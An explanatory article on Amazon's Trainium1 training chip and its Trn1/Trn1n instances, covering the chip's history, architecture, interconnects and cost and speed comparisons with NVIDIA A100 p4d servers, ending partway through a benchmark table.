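# AWS Trainium1 and Trn1 instances: Amazon's first custom training accelerator

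## What is Trainium1, and why did Amazon build it?

Trainium1 is the first chip that Amazon designed for training neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, built it for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. AWS announced the chip in December 2020. It does not sell the chip, but since October 2022 customers have rented servers that contain it through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). AWS calls each rented server an "instance", and the Trainium1 instances are called Trn1 and Trn1n. They are usually compared with p4d, an AWS instance with eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips.

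AWS documents call the chip simply "Trainium". The 1 separates it from the later Trainium2 and Trainium3.

### What training takes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up mostly of a table of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer turns the input into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another, with some simpler operations in between. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the layers and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works backward to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a large model, the computer can repeat these steps, one batch at a time, a hundred thousand times or more.

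Nearly all of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose X holds a batch of B inputs with n numbers each, and W is a layer's n × m table of weights. The forward step computes XW, which takes about 2Bnm operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The backward step needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find the adjustment to W and one to find the error to pass back to the previous layer. Training on an input therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference (running the finished network). A specialised chip makes sense for this work because it can devote its area to multiplying matrices and leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs.

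Training a large model can take more memory than a single server has. A common training method keeps four numbers for every weight: the weight, its latest computed slope (the gradient), and two running averages that steady the updates. At 32 bits each, they take up 16 bytes per weight. A model with a billion weights therefore needs 16 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, needs 2,800. According to AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available*, one Trainium1 chip has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the large memory beside the processor, and a full server of sixteen chips has 512. Storing these numbers for GPT-3 would take at least six such servers.

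FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits and covers the same range of sizes, but keeps only two or three digits. Chips multiply BF16 numbers faster, and the numbers take up half the space. But training changes weights in small steps, and rounding to BF16 can erase those changes. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If a weight is exactly 1, adding 0.001 and rounding to the nearest BF16 number gives 1 again, so the weight stays at 1 even after a thousand such updates.

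Stochastic rounding gets around this by rounding up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each neighbouring value is. In the example, the weight has about a 13 percent chance of rounding up to 1.0078 and otherwise stays at 1, so the average result is the correct 1.001. After a thousand such updates, the weight will be near 2. Trainium1 does this rounding in hardware, and AWS promised accuracy close to FP32 at close to BF16 speed.

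### Dividing the work

Since one chip is too small and too slow to train a large model, engineers spread the training over many chips. The three standard ways to divide the work put very different loads on the connections between chips.

Data parallelism divides each batch of training examples among the chips. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its share, and then the chips average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't help when the model is too large to fit on one chip.

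Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes its part of every product. This reduces the memory each chip needs, but the chips have to exchange partial results inside each layer, many times per batch, and they sit idle when the links between them are slow.

With pipeline parallelism, each chip (or set of chips) runs a consecutive group of layers and passes its output to the next. Only the results at the boundaries between groups are sent, so less data moves between chips. However, chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With four stages and a single batch, each stage is idle 75 percent of the time. Splitting the batch into twelve pieces and feeding them in one after another reduces that to 20 percent.

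Large training runs usually combine all three. The chips also wait for one another at every step, so one failed server can stop the whole job. Rami Sinno, who directs silicon engineering at Annapurna, told SiliconANGLE for *Amazon’s secretive AI weapon* (2024) that training lasts hours, days or weeks, and customers can't have servers drop out in the middle.

### How Amazon came to make chips

Amazon's move into chips began with ordinary servers. In 2013 James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, wrote an internal paper for Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, urging AWS to design its own chips. Hamilton told GeekWire (2023) he had reasoned that without them, Amazon would lose the ability to innovate in its servers and would depend on other companies for critical parts. A few weeks later, he met Nafea Bshara in Seattle. Bshara had co-founded the Israeli company Annapurna Labs two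 years earlier.

Hamilton thought Annapurna's designs could be the basis for the next version of Nitro, the chips that now handle networking, storage and security in AWS servers. He also asked for a server processor built on the Arm architecture, which is common in phones. Bshara declined because the market wasn't ready.

The two companies worked together on Nitro, and Amazon bought the startup in January 2015. Amazon confirmed the purchase but not the price. The usual figure of $350 million comes from unnamed sources cited in Globes' *Amazon acquires Annapurna Labs for $350m* (2015). Verge's *Amazon Buys Stealthy Israeli Chip Startup Annapurna Labs* (2015) gave a range of $350 to $400 million for the networking-chip firm, which had close to a hundred employees.

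Amazon did release the Arm processor, Graviton, in 2018. It runs general computing such as websites and databases. Annapurna's first AI chip was Inferentia, which only does inference. Amazon announced it in 2018 and opened it to customers in December 2019, as Fortune (2019) reported.

In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *How AWS is computing the future of the cloud* (2020), Jassy explained why AWS had built a chip for inference before one for training. He said AWS had regarded training as "reasonably well-covered", and that inference accounts for about 90 percent of the cost of large models in regular use. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, already made 80 percent of its predictions on Inferentia. The interview appeared on the morning of 1 December 2020, and later that morning Jassy announced a training chip at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference.

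### The reasons for a training chip

Jassy said in the keynote that AWS wanted to keep improving what customers got for their money in training, and that to do so "we're going to have to invest in our own chips" (quoted in Waters, 2020, *With Trainium Chip, AWS Lowers Cost Barrier to Machine Learning Training*). AWS's product page, which Waters also quoted, noted that many development teams have a fixed training budget, which limits how often they can retrain a model and how much they can try. Training costs therefore mattered even if inference made up 90 percent of the bill. The following year, Amazon (2021) put more weight on models' growing use of data, and said training could be "prohibitively expensive" even on the fastest instances available.

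Amazon's public case for Trainium in 2020 rested on price. In August 2023, during the generative AI boom, Jassy gave investors a different account, GeekWire reported. He said Amazon had started on its own AI chips several years earlier because there was only one viable option on the market and supply was scarce, and because the company had experience in chips. This may well be true, and it fits Hamilton's old worry about dependence on suppliers, but Jassy was recalling the decision in the middle of a GPU shortage.

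Amazon presumably also wanted better margins, though its 2020 announcement focused on benefits to customers. In the 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy expected Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to earn it better margins on inference than other firms' chips would. He was referring to later generations, but the same reasoning applies to any chip that lets a cloud company avoid paying NVIDIA's markup. *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) described the whole effort as an attempt to reduce reliance on NVIDIA. Google had already put its own AI chip, the TPU, in its cloud in 2018.

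According to Sinno, the team began in secret, recruited engineers for a project it could not describe publicly, and designed the architecture from scratch. Sinno gives few dates for this work.

### What AWS announced in 2020

In the same keynote, Jassy announced another alternative to NVIDIA alongside Trainium1: instances with up to eight Gaudi accelerators, training chips from Habana Labs, which Intel had bought in 2019. He promised up to 40 percent better price-performance than AWS's best GPU instances, meaning up to 40 percent more work per dollar, or about 29 percent less money for the same work. Intel (2020) noted in the small print that the figure came from AWS's internal testing. Jassy then said Trainium would be "even more cost-effective than the Habana chip", according to CRN's *50-Plus Biggest AWS Announcements From re:Invent 2020* (2020).

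AWS was bringing in a partner's training chip, Gaudi, while announcing that its own chip would beat it. The most likely reason is that Gaudi would be available sooner. AIwire's *At AWS re:Invent 2020, AWS Unveils Habana Gaudi AI Chips* (2020) reports that AWS planned the Gaudi instances for the first half of 2021 and Trainium for the second half.

AWS also promised more teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) than any other machine-learning instance in the cloud. It published no benchmarks, and VentureBeat noted the same day that it was unclear how Trainium would compare with Google's TPUs.

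The same VentureBeat article mistakenly credits Trainium with 30 percent higher throughput and 45 percent lower "cost-per-inference" than AWS's standard GPU instances. Those figures describe Inferentia, and cost per inference would be an odd measure for a chip sold on its ability to train models. Two days later, Waters attributed both figures to Inferentia and named the comparison as AWS's G4 GPU instances. TechSpot's *Amazon is ditching Nvidia GPUs in favor of their own silicon* also gives them for Inferentia against G4, in a story about Alexa's move to Inferentia. Amazon had announced that move in November 2020, before Trainium was public. As of December 2020, AWS had released no measured results for Trainium1.

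### From announcement to rental

AWS only partly met its date. On 30 November 2021, at the next re:Invent, it opened a preview of Trn1 that customers could sign up for (*Announcing preview of Amazon EC2 Trn1 instances*, 2021). The Gaudi instances were already available by then. Trn1 became generally available, meaning any customer could rent the servers, on 10 October 2022, more than nine months after the end of the promised half-year. Amazon (2022) first offered them in two regions, Northern Virginia and Oregon, and raised its claimed saving over p4d from "up to 40%" at the preview to "up to 50%".

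Trn1n followed on 13 April 2023. Instances with the next chip, Trainium2, became generally available on 3 December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available*, 2024). For a little under 26 months, therefore, Trainium1 was the newest Trainium chip the public could rent.

Amazon has used "second-generation" for both Trainium1 and Trainium2. AWS called Trainium1 its "second-generation" machine-learning chip, counting Inferentia as the first, and David Brown, the vice president in charge of EC2, used the same phrase in the press release. Trainium1's two processor cores are numbered the same way, as NeuronCore-v2, although no earlier Trainium existed. Amazon later switched to counting within the Trainium family. In an undated tour of the Annapurna lab, it used "second-generation chip" for Trainium2, and in his 2026 letter Jassy called Trainium2 the "second version" of the company's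 AI silicon. "Second-generation" therefore means Trainium1 in a document from 2022, and almost certainly Trainium2 in one from 2025.

### The three sizes

Customers could choose among three instances. The chip counts and bandwidths below come from AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances*. The uses for the two Trn1 sizes come from Data Center Dynamics, and the use for Trn1n comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1n instances, optimized for network-intensive generative AI models* (2023).

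| Instance | Trainium1 chips | Network bandwidth (gigabits per second) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| trn1.2xlarge | 1 | up to 12.5 | Experiments on a single chip; cheap training of small models |
| trn1.32xlarge | 16 | 800 | Training large models |
| trn1n.32xlarge | 16 | 1,600 | Training large models that need heavy traffic between servers |

The 2 and 32 in the instance names are EC2's general size labels, not chip counts, though they happen to match the number of NeuronCores in each instance.

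Trn1n has the same sixteen chips and memory as the large Trn1. Its extra bandwidth is for jobs in which servers spend much of their time exchanging results. AWS gave as examples large language models and "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of input through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, often on different chips.

AWS offered Trn1 instances with either one Trainium chip or sixteen. A team could test its code on the small instance at little cost, but that instance has no Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's fast network connection between servers. If a model outgrew the single chip's 32 gigabytes of memory, the team had to rent all sixteen chips.

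## How does the chip work, and how are many joined together?

Besides its two NeuronCores, a Trainium1 chip has two stacks of HBM that hold a total of 32 GiB (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte). Much of the rest of the chip moves data: 32 circuits that copy it, six small processors that handle communication with other chips, and four ports to neighbouring chips. These counts come from AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for people who program the cores directly.

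The chip has 55 billion transistors, according to two AWS engineers, Diamant and Edler von Koch (2022), in *Optimizing ML workloads with AWS Inferentia & Trainium*. The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines* gives the manufacturing process as 7 nanometres but cites no source. That figure is plausible, since NVIDIA's A100 is a 7-nanometre chip with 54 billion transistors, nearly as many.

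### From HBM into the core

Before a core's arithmetic units can work on data in HBM, the core's sixteen DMA (direct memory access) engines must copy it into the state buffer (SBUF), a 24 MiB memory on the core. Results of matrix multiplications go into a separate 2 MiB memory, the partial sum buffer (PSUM). Other parts of the core process these results and write them to SBUF, and the DMA engines then copy them to HBM.

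The HBM supplies 820 GB/s, or 410 GB/s for each core when both are busy. At 410 GB/s, filling SBUF takes about 61 microseconds, during which a core can do more than five billion arithmetic operations. To stay busy, a core has to do about 224 operations for every byte it fetches, so it must use each number many times before discarding it.

The compiler, or a programmer writing code by hand, decides in advance what to copy into SBUF, where to put it and when to overwrite it. GPUs also have some fast memory that programs manage themselves, but much of the fast memory near their processors is cache. The hardware keeps recently used data there, and a program that needs data that isn't in the cache has to wait for HBM. According to *A Multi-Engine Dataflow for MoE Decoding on AWS Tranium* (2026), software-managed memory like SBUF is common to a whole class of AI chips, and Trainium3 still uses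 it.

Neural networks suit this arrangement because training mostly repeats the same operations in the same order for every batch. The compiler can therefore schedule a copy to run well before the core needs the data. But the hardware can't correct a bad schedule, so the chip's actual speed depends heavily on its software.

### The tensor engine

Each core has four processing units, called engines. The tensor engine multiplies matrices. It is a systolic array, a 128 × 128 grid of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running sum and pass the sum to the next unit.

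To multiply two matrices, the engine first loads a block of one, which AWS calls the stationary matrix, into the grid, with one number in each unit. It then streams the other, the moving matrix, through the grid at 128 numbers per cycle. Each moving number travels along a row and is multiplied by 128 stationary numbers, while the running sums travel down the columns. Every cycle, 128 sums leave the bottom of the grid for PSUM. A single read from SBUF therefore supplies 128 multiplications, and no intermediate results go back to memory.

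One such operation can handle a stationary block of at most 128 × 128 numbers and a moving block of at most 128 × 512. The software has to cut larger matrices into blocks of this size, called tiles. The 512 limit comes from PSUM, which has eight banks of 128 rows, with room for 512 FP32 numbers in each row.

PSUM can also add new results to the numbers it already holds. Suppose a 128 × 256 matrix multiplies a 256 × 512 matrix. Each output is a sum of 256 products, but the grid can only sum 128 at a time. The tensor engine multiplies the first halves and writes the result to a bank, then multiplies the second halves, and PSUM adds that result to the first. It adds in FP32 even when the inputs are BF16, so rounding errors build up less over a long sum. Because PSUM has eight banks, the tensor engine can start on new outputs while other engines read out the finished ones.

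*NeuronMLP* (2025) notes that the stationary matrix must be stored in SBUF in transposed form, with its rows and columns swapped. The tensor engine can transpose the matrix by multiplying it by an identity matrix, but that uses cycles that could have gone to the model's arithmetic.

### The other three engines

Between the big multiplications, a network needs many simpler operations. The speeds in this table come from the programming guide and AWS's *NeuronCore-v2 Architecture*.

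| Engine | Clock (GHz) | Peak (TFLOPS) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 2.8 | 92 in BF16 | Matrix multiplication |
| Vector | 1.12 | 2.3 in FP32 | Outputs that depend on several inputs, such as sums, averages and maxima |
| Scalar | 1.4 | 2.9 in FP32 | Outputs that depend on one input, such as exponentials and square roots |
| GpSimd | 1.4 | not given | Anything else, on eight small processors that run ordinary C or C++ code |

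Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, uses two of the chip's engines. The vector engine finds the largest score in the row. The scalar engine subtracts it from every score and takes the exponential in one instruction, adding up the results as it goes. The vector engine then divides each exponential by the total. For a language model that must not use later words, the GpSimd engine can first mask out their scores.

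All four engines run at once, each with its own instruction stream, and the compiler inserts the signals that make one engine wait for another's results. However, the vector and GpSimd engines can't use SBUF at the same time, and the vector and scalar engines can't use PSUM at the same time.

In a 2021 keynote, Peter DeSantis of AWS argued that specialised AI processors usually give up the flexibility that researchers like in GPUs, which he called "premature optimization". The Next Platform reported that he presented Trainium1's sixteen programmable processors, eight per core, as the solution. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, see a remaining risk. Designers fix the balance between engines years ahead, so a model that needs a different balance will leave one engine idle while another limits the speed. They were writing about Trainium2, which has the same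 four engines as Trainium1.

This can happen on Trainium1 during attention, the step in which a language model weighs each word against the others. The sums in attention are often only 128 products long, so one tile operation finishes 128 × 512 scores in 183 nanoseconds, but the vector engine needs 457 nanoseconds to go over them just once. In ordinary layers, the sums are thousands of products long, so the vector engine has plenty of time.

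### Peak speed, and two sets of figures

The tensor engine's peak follows from its size. It has 128 × 128 = 16,384 units, and each does a multiplication and an addition per cycle. At 2.8 GHz:

16,384 × 2 × 2.8 billion ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Two cores total about 184 TFLOPS. AWS's *Trainium Architecture* gives 190 TFLOPS per chip, and *HLAT* (2024), a paper on a language model trained on Trn1, gives half that, 95, per core. These higher figures would require a 2.9 GHz clock. The 3 percent difference may be due to rounding.

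These speeds apply to BF16 and three other formats, including cFP8, AWS's configurable 8-bit format. Using cFP8 instead of BF16 therefore saves memory but doesn't make multiplication faster. FP32 runs at a quarter of the speed.

AWS has also published higher figures, about 11 percent above the rest:

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), one chip | 380 trillion operations per second | 420 trillion operations per second |
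| BF16, sixteen chips | 3.04 petaflops | 3.4 petaflops |
| FP32, sixteen chips | 760 TFLOPS | 840 TFLOPS |
| BF16, 30,000 chips | 6 exaflops | 6.3 exaflops |

A petaflop here is a thousand TFLOPS, and an exaflop is a million. The lower figures are in AWS's current documentation and on its product page. Diamant and Edler von Koch gave both of the higher sixteen-chip figures in 2022. When AWS launched Trn1n in 2023, it repeated the 3.4 petaflops and gave 6.3 exaflops. The 420 figure appears in an older version of *Trainium Architecture*.

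The higher figures all fit a chip that does 210 TFLOPS in BF16, and the lower ones fit 190 TFLOPS, if 6 exaflops is 5.7 rounded up. Reaching 210 would take a 3.2 GHz clock, but Diamant and Edler von Koch gave the clock as 3 GHz on the same slide as the 3.4 petaflops figure. The most likely explanation is that AWS planned a faster clock, lowered it, and kept using some of the old numbers. The lower figures are safer to use.

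The published figures for memory bandwidth also conflict. Sixteen chips at 820 GB/s each give 13.1 TB/s, which matches the engineers' figure, but AWS's product page lists 9.8 TB/s for the same server. That is about 610 GB/s per chip, which matches no other AWS figure for the chip.

### A worked example

Suppose a core has to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16. The software cuts the stationary matrix into 32 × 32 tiles. The moving matrix is 32 tiles deep and 8 wide, because its tiles can be 512 columns across. That makes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 tile operations. Each takes 512 cycles, one per column:

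8,192 × 512 = 4.19 million cycles, or about 1.5 milliseconds at 2.8 GHz

Loading the stationary tiles adds almost nothing, because the engine can load the next tile while it works on the current one.

This only holds if data arrives in time. If the core fetched both tiles from HBM for every operation, it would move 1.34 gigabytes, which takes 3.3 milliseconds at 410 GB/s, and the tensor engine would spend more than half its time waiting for data. Each matrix takes up 32 MiB, which is too large to fit whole in SBUF. But the software can keep half of one matrix there while it streams the other matrix through, then repeat with the second half. This cuts the traffic to about 134 megabytes, which takes 0.33 milliseconds, and the DMA engines can copy the data while the tensor engine works.

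The engine is much less efficient with small inputs. A tile operation takes at least 64 cycles, however few columns the moving matrix has. With a single column, the engine does only one cycle's worth of useful work in that time and wastes over 98 percent of its capacity. Multiplying a 4096 × 4096 matrix by one column takes 1,024 tile operations and about 23 microseconds, the same as multiplying it by 64 columns. AWS advises making the large matrix the stationary one in such cases. The operation takes twice as long if the large matrix is the moving one.

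Even then, the bottleneck is memory rather than the tensor engine. The core needs about 82 microseconds to fetch the matrix from HBM, and the arithmetic takes that long only with about 224 columns. Training usually has that many columns because it handles large batches of examples, but a chatbot writing one word at a time for a single user does not. Gadi Hutt of Annapurna told The Next Platform that memory, not computation, limits inference with large language models.

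### How stochastic rounding works

The engines calculate in FP32, so in BF16 training the core has to round each new weight before storing it. In the earlier example, where a weight of 1 receives an update of 0.001, the chance of rounding up is the size of the update divided by the gap to the next BF16 number:

0.001 ÷ 0.0078125 = 0.128

Hardware commonly does this by adding a random number before rounding. FP32 has sixteen more binary digits than BF16, and for 1.001 those extra digits amount to about 8,389 out of 65,536. The circuit adds a random number from 0 to 65,535 to them and then cuts them off. In 12.8 percent of cases, the addition carries into the remaining digits and the weight is rounded up.

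Any single result is less accurate than with ordinary rounding, but the errors tend to cancel out. After a thousand updates in the example, the weight is typically within about 0.08 of the correct value. *Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that over n additions, the worst-case error grows in proportion to n with ordinary rounding but, with high probability, only in proportion to the square root of n with stochastic rounding.

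The drawback is that every rounding needs a new random number. DeSantis said in the 2021 keynote that hardly anyone used the method on other processors because it took too much computation, so AWS had built it into the chip. NVIDIA added it to its GPUs later, with the Blackwell generation. The method is optional on Trainium1, where the core rounds to the nearest number by default, according to AWS.

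### Sixteen chips in one server

The large Trn1 and Trn1n servers connect their sixteen chips with NeuronLink, AWS's direct link between chips. The chips form a 4 × 4 torus, a grid whose edges wrap around so that the last chip in each row and column also connects to the first. Each chip has four neighbours, one for each port.

Data for a chip further away has to pass through others. From any chip, four of the other fifteen are one hop away, six are two, four are three and one is four. The Next Platform's statement that any two chips are two hops apart is true only on average. Averaging gradients works well on a torus because the chips can pass partial sums around in rings, exchanging data only with their neighbours. Inferentia2, AWS's second inference chip, is nearly the same piece of silicon with two ports instead of four. Hutt said a simple ring is enough for inference, while training needs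 more links to keep the number of hops down.

Diamant and Edler von Koch gave NeuronLink's bandwidth as 768 GB/s, against 600 GB/s for the GPUs in p4d. Patel and colleagues point out that Trainium's links run directly from one chip to another, while NVIDIA's go through switches that connect every GPU to every other. A GPU can therefore exchange its full 600 GB/s with any other GPU, but a Trainium1 chip can exchange only 192 GB/s with any one neighbour if the 768 GB/s is the total over four ports. The 768 figure is itself in some doubt, because AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1/Trn1n Architecture* lists 384 for Trn1 and 768 for Trn1n in a column that has no heading but is apparently for NeuronLink.

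The six communication processors on each chip let it exchange data without interrupting the NeuronCores. GPUs use the same cores for communication and computation, so users have to decide how many to give to each. Patel and colleagues consider AWS's approach the cleaner design.

### Servers into clusters

Traffic between servers goes over EFA. A large Trn1 server has 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second of EFA bandwidth. That is 6.25 GB/s for each of its 16 chips, less than a hundredth of the 768 GB/s claimed for NeuronLink. Because of this gap, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism, which requires constant exchanges between chips, inside a server and use data or pipeline parallelism between servers.

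In data parallelism, a model with 10 billion weights has 20 gigabytes of gradients in BF16, and the usual method of averaging them has each server send about twice that amount. At full network speed, this takes 0.4 seconds per batch on Trn1 and 0.2 seconds on Trn1n, though a server can send some of the gradients while still working backward through the layers.

AWS claimed up to 20 percent faster training on Trn1n, which has twice the network bandwidth of Trn1. Doubling the bandwidth at best halves the time that chips spend waiting for the network, so only a job that spends at least 40 percent of its time on Trn1 waiting could finish in 20 percent less time. Most jobs probably gain less. In the 2021 keynote, DeSantis put the communication overhead of training a model like GPT-3 at 7 percent on Trn1n. The same job would spend twice as long on communication with Trn1's bandwidth, so Trn1n would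 cut its training time by only 6 or 7 percent.

In 2024, Patel and colleagues called Trainium1 "underwhelming" for training generative models, and blamed software bugs and its networking, both within and between servers. The competition by then was NVIDIA's H100, which they list as having 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other servers, eight times as much as a Trn1 chip and four times as much as a Trn1n chip. But an H100 also does about five times as much arithmetic, so it has more data to exchange. Relative to its speed, a Trn1n chip has slightly more bandwidth between servers than an H100. The criticism of the network between servers is therefore fair for Trn1 but much weaker for Trn1n.

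AWS places both kinds of server in what it calls EC2 UltraClusters, whose "nonblocking" network lets all servers send at full speed at once. The AWS product page gives the maximum as 30,000 Trainium chips, or 1,875 full servers, while the architecture page gives "over 100,000". The larger number probably refers to Trainium2, for which The Next Platform reported a target of 100,000 chips in 2023. The 30,000 figure is more credible for Trainium1 because AWS gave it together with a total speed that roughly matches that of 30,000 first-generation chips.

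## Was it cheaper or faster than NVIDIA A100 instances?

At the list prices of the time, training a large language model cost much less on Trn1 than on p4d, but Trn1 was only slightly faster and sometimes slower. In the broadest comparison, *Distributed Training of Large Language Models on AWS Trainium* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports Trn1 speeds from 7 percent below p4d's to 25 percent above, and savings of 29 to 46 percent. All ten authors worked for AWS.

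### The launch claim

In October 2022, Amazon promised "up to 50%" lower training costs than p4d instances but didn't specify a model or number format. AWS (2022) separately announced that the launch software supported only language models, which narrows the possibilities slightly. The announcement's examples were BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, and a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, but AWS didn't tie the 50 percent to either.

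Watanabe (2023), in *Amazon EC2 シリコン革命 / Amazon EC2 Silicon Innovation*, a talk for AWS Japan, reported that Trn1 trained BERT-Large 2.3 times faster than a "GPU cluster", for 72 percent less money and with 47 percent less power. The slide doesn't name the GPU, but it was probably the A100, because the price of p4d, an A100 instance, implies almost the same saving. At on-demand prices (what customers pay by the hour, without a commitment), Trn1 cost 65.6 percent as much as p4d. If it also finished 2.3 times faster, the same job would cost about 28.5 percent as much, a saving of about 71.5 percent.

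This test used FP32, the format that favours Trn1 most. AWS said Trn1's peak speed was five times p4d's in FP32 but only 1.4 times in BF16. Large models are usually trained mostly in 16-bit formats, so the 72 percent figure is a poor guide to the cost of training them.

### The two servers on paper

The table compares the large Trn1 server with p4d. Most of the figures come from Fu and colleagues.

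| | trn1.32xlarge | p4d.24xlarge |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 Trainium1 | 8 A100 |
| Peak BF16 speed (TFLOPS) | 3,040 | 2,496 |
| Chip memory (GB) | 512 | 320 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s per chip) | 384 | 600 |
| Network (gigabits per second) | 800 | 400 |
| On-demand price per hour | $21.50 | $32.77 |

Trn1's memory bandwidth comes from Diamant and Edler von Koch, and p4d's follows from NVIDIA's specification of 1,555 GB/s per A100. If the 9.8 TB/s on AWS's product page were used instead, Trn1 would have less memory bandwidth than p4d. AWS's figures for chip-to-chip links also conflict. The 384 GB/s figure is probably right for Trn1, because Diamant also co-wrote the 2024 paper and the 2022 slides give 768 GB/s beside Trn1n's name. Each A100 has faster links but also does more arithmetic, and the ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed is about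 the same for both chips.

The launch post also gave Trn1 four times p4d's network bandwidth. That is true only of Trn1n. Trn1 has twice as much.

The price difference matters more than any other in the table. If the two servers were equally fast, a job would cost 34 percent less on Trn1. Trn1 would have to be 31 percent faster to save 50 percent, but its peak BF16 speed is only 22 percent higher. That would give a saving of 46 percent if both servers used the same share of their peak. With the older figure of 3.4 petaflops for Trn1, the same calculation gives 52 percent. AWS may have calculated its "up to 50%" figure this way, but the match could be a coincidence.

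### Five models on 32 servers

Fu and colleagues trained five language models in BF16, each on 32 Trn1 servers and on 32 p4d servers. The p4d servers ran NeMo, NVIDIA's own training software. For each model, the team measured throughput and calculated the cost of processing 4,194,304 tokens (words or pieces of words), a common amount for one update of the weights:

cost = (hourly price × servers ÷ 3,600) × (4,194,304 ÷ tokens per second)

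Trn1's speed advantage was greatest on the smallest and largest models, Llama 2 7B (7 billion weights) and GPT-175B (175 billion, the size of GPT-3). It was no faster on GPT-23B. The highest reported speed-up, 24.6 percent, would save 47.3 percent at these prices, not the reported 46.3 percent, so one of the two reported figures is slightly off.

The small model benefited from the network. After every batch, the servers have to average about 14 GB of gradients, and Trn1 has twice the bandwidth for it. For the others, much depended on how many pipeline stages each server type needed:

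| Model | Stages on Trn1 | Stages on p4d |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-23B | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-175B | 8 | 16 |

More stages mean more idle time. Trn1 needs fewer stages for the largest models because it can split each layer over all 32 of its NeuronCores, while p4d can split a layer over only eight GPUs within a server. For GPT-175B on 64 servers, Fu and colleagues put the idle time at 2.7 percent on Trn1 and 5.8 percent on p4d. Trn1 needed more stages than p4d for GPT-23B, and the team attributed the poor result to this.

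Memory also set a minimum cluster size. GPT-175B ran on eight Trn1 servers, which have 4,096 GB of memory, but not on eight p4d servers, which have 2,560 GB. This is consistent with the 2,800 GB that a common training method needs to store the weights, gradients and averages for a model of that size.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their results for p4d, the GPU baseline, don't fully match what other companies had reported for A100s, and attribute this to differences in network, memory size and memory bandwidth. Their test is therefore a fair guide for an AWS customer choosing between Trn1 and p4d, but is less useful for judging A100s in a cluster with a faster network.

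### HLAT: a full training run

*HLAT* describes Amazon's attempt to find out whether Trainium1 could get through weeks of training and produce a good model, which short speed tests can't show. Amazon trained language models with 7 and 70 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens of public text, using up to 4,096 Trainium1 chips in 256 large servers. The models' design followed Llama, Meta's family of openly released models.

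The 7B model ran on 64 servers. Each copy of the model fit on four chips, with every layer split across their eight cores and without pipeline parallelism, so the servers held 256 copies. Each batch had 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each copy processed four sequences before all the copies averaged their gradients. At that batch size, training on 1.8 trillion tokens takes about 430,000 updates.

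Llama 2 70B is harder to divide. Its 64 query heads, which are parallel parts of the attention step, split evenly over a server's 32 cores, but it has only eight key-value heads, probably because its designers had eight-GPU servers in mind. In their benchmark, Fu and colleagues gave each core two query heads and stored every key-value head on four cores. Splitting everything eight ways instead made training 25 percent slower, because it required more pipeline stages and more recomputation of intermediate results.

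#### Precision

*HLAT* compared three precision settings for training a 7B model. With plain BF16, training diverged, meaning the error grew instead of shrinking. BF16 with stochastic rounding did about as well as mixed precision, which multiplies in 16 bits but keeps a more precise copy of the weights. *HLAT* used stochastic rounding because it was faster and took less memory.

At 70B, however, stochastic rounding converged worse, so whether AWS's promise of near-FP32 accuracy holds evidently depends on the model. AWS's *Frugality meets Accuracy* reports that a 20B model, between the two sizes, followed the same error curve when trained with stochastic rounding on Trn1 as in a mixed-precision run on A100s. The Trn1 run lasted at most 10,000 steps on a small set of Wikipedia text, so problems could still appear later in training.

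Even at 7B, training became unstable when the running average of squared gradients had a long memory (a setting of 0.99) and recovered with a shorter one (0.95). *HLAT* links the instability to stochastic rounding. The rounding also made some weights differ between cores that should have held identical copies, though the effect was small.

#### Uptime

Hardware failures and network timeouts interrupted training. The main run was active 98.81 percent of the time, with software that automatically restarted it from the last saved state. An experimental run of 600 billion tokens without automatic restarts was active only 77.83 percent of the time. Customers also pay for idle servers, so each token would have cost 27 percent more at the lower figure. *HLAT* gives no uptime for p4d, so it doesn't show which server is more reliable.

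#### Was the model "on par"?

*HLAT* claims quality on par with Llama, which Meta trained on NVIDIA GPUs, and with OpenLLaMA, an open counterpart trained on Google's TPUs. These are the scores for the 7B models, in percent. The averages are calculated from the seven rows above them.

| Test | HLAT | OpenLLaMA 1 | OpenLLaMA 2 | Llama 1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.3 | 30.6 | 41.1 | 35.1 | 45.3 |
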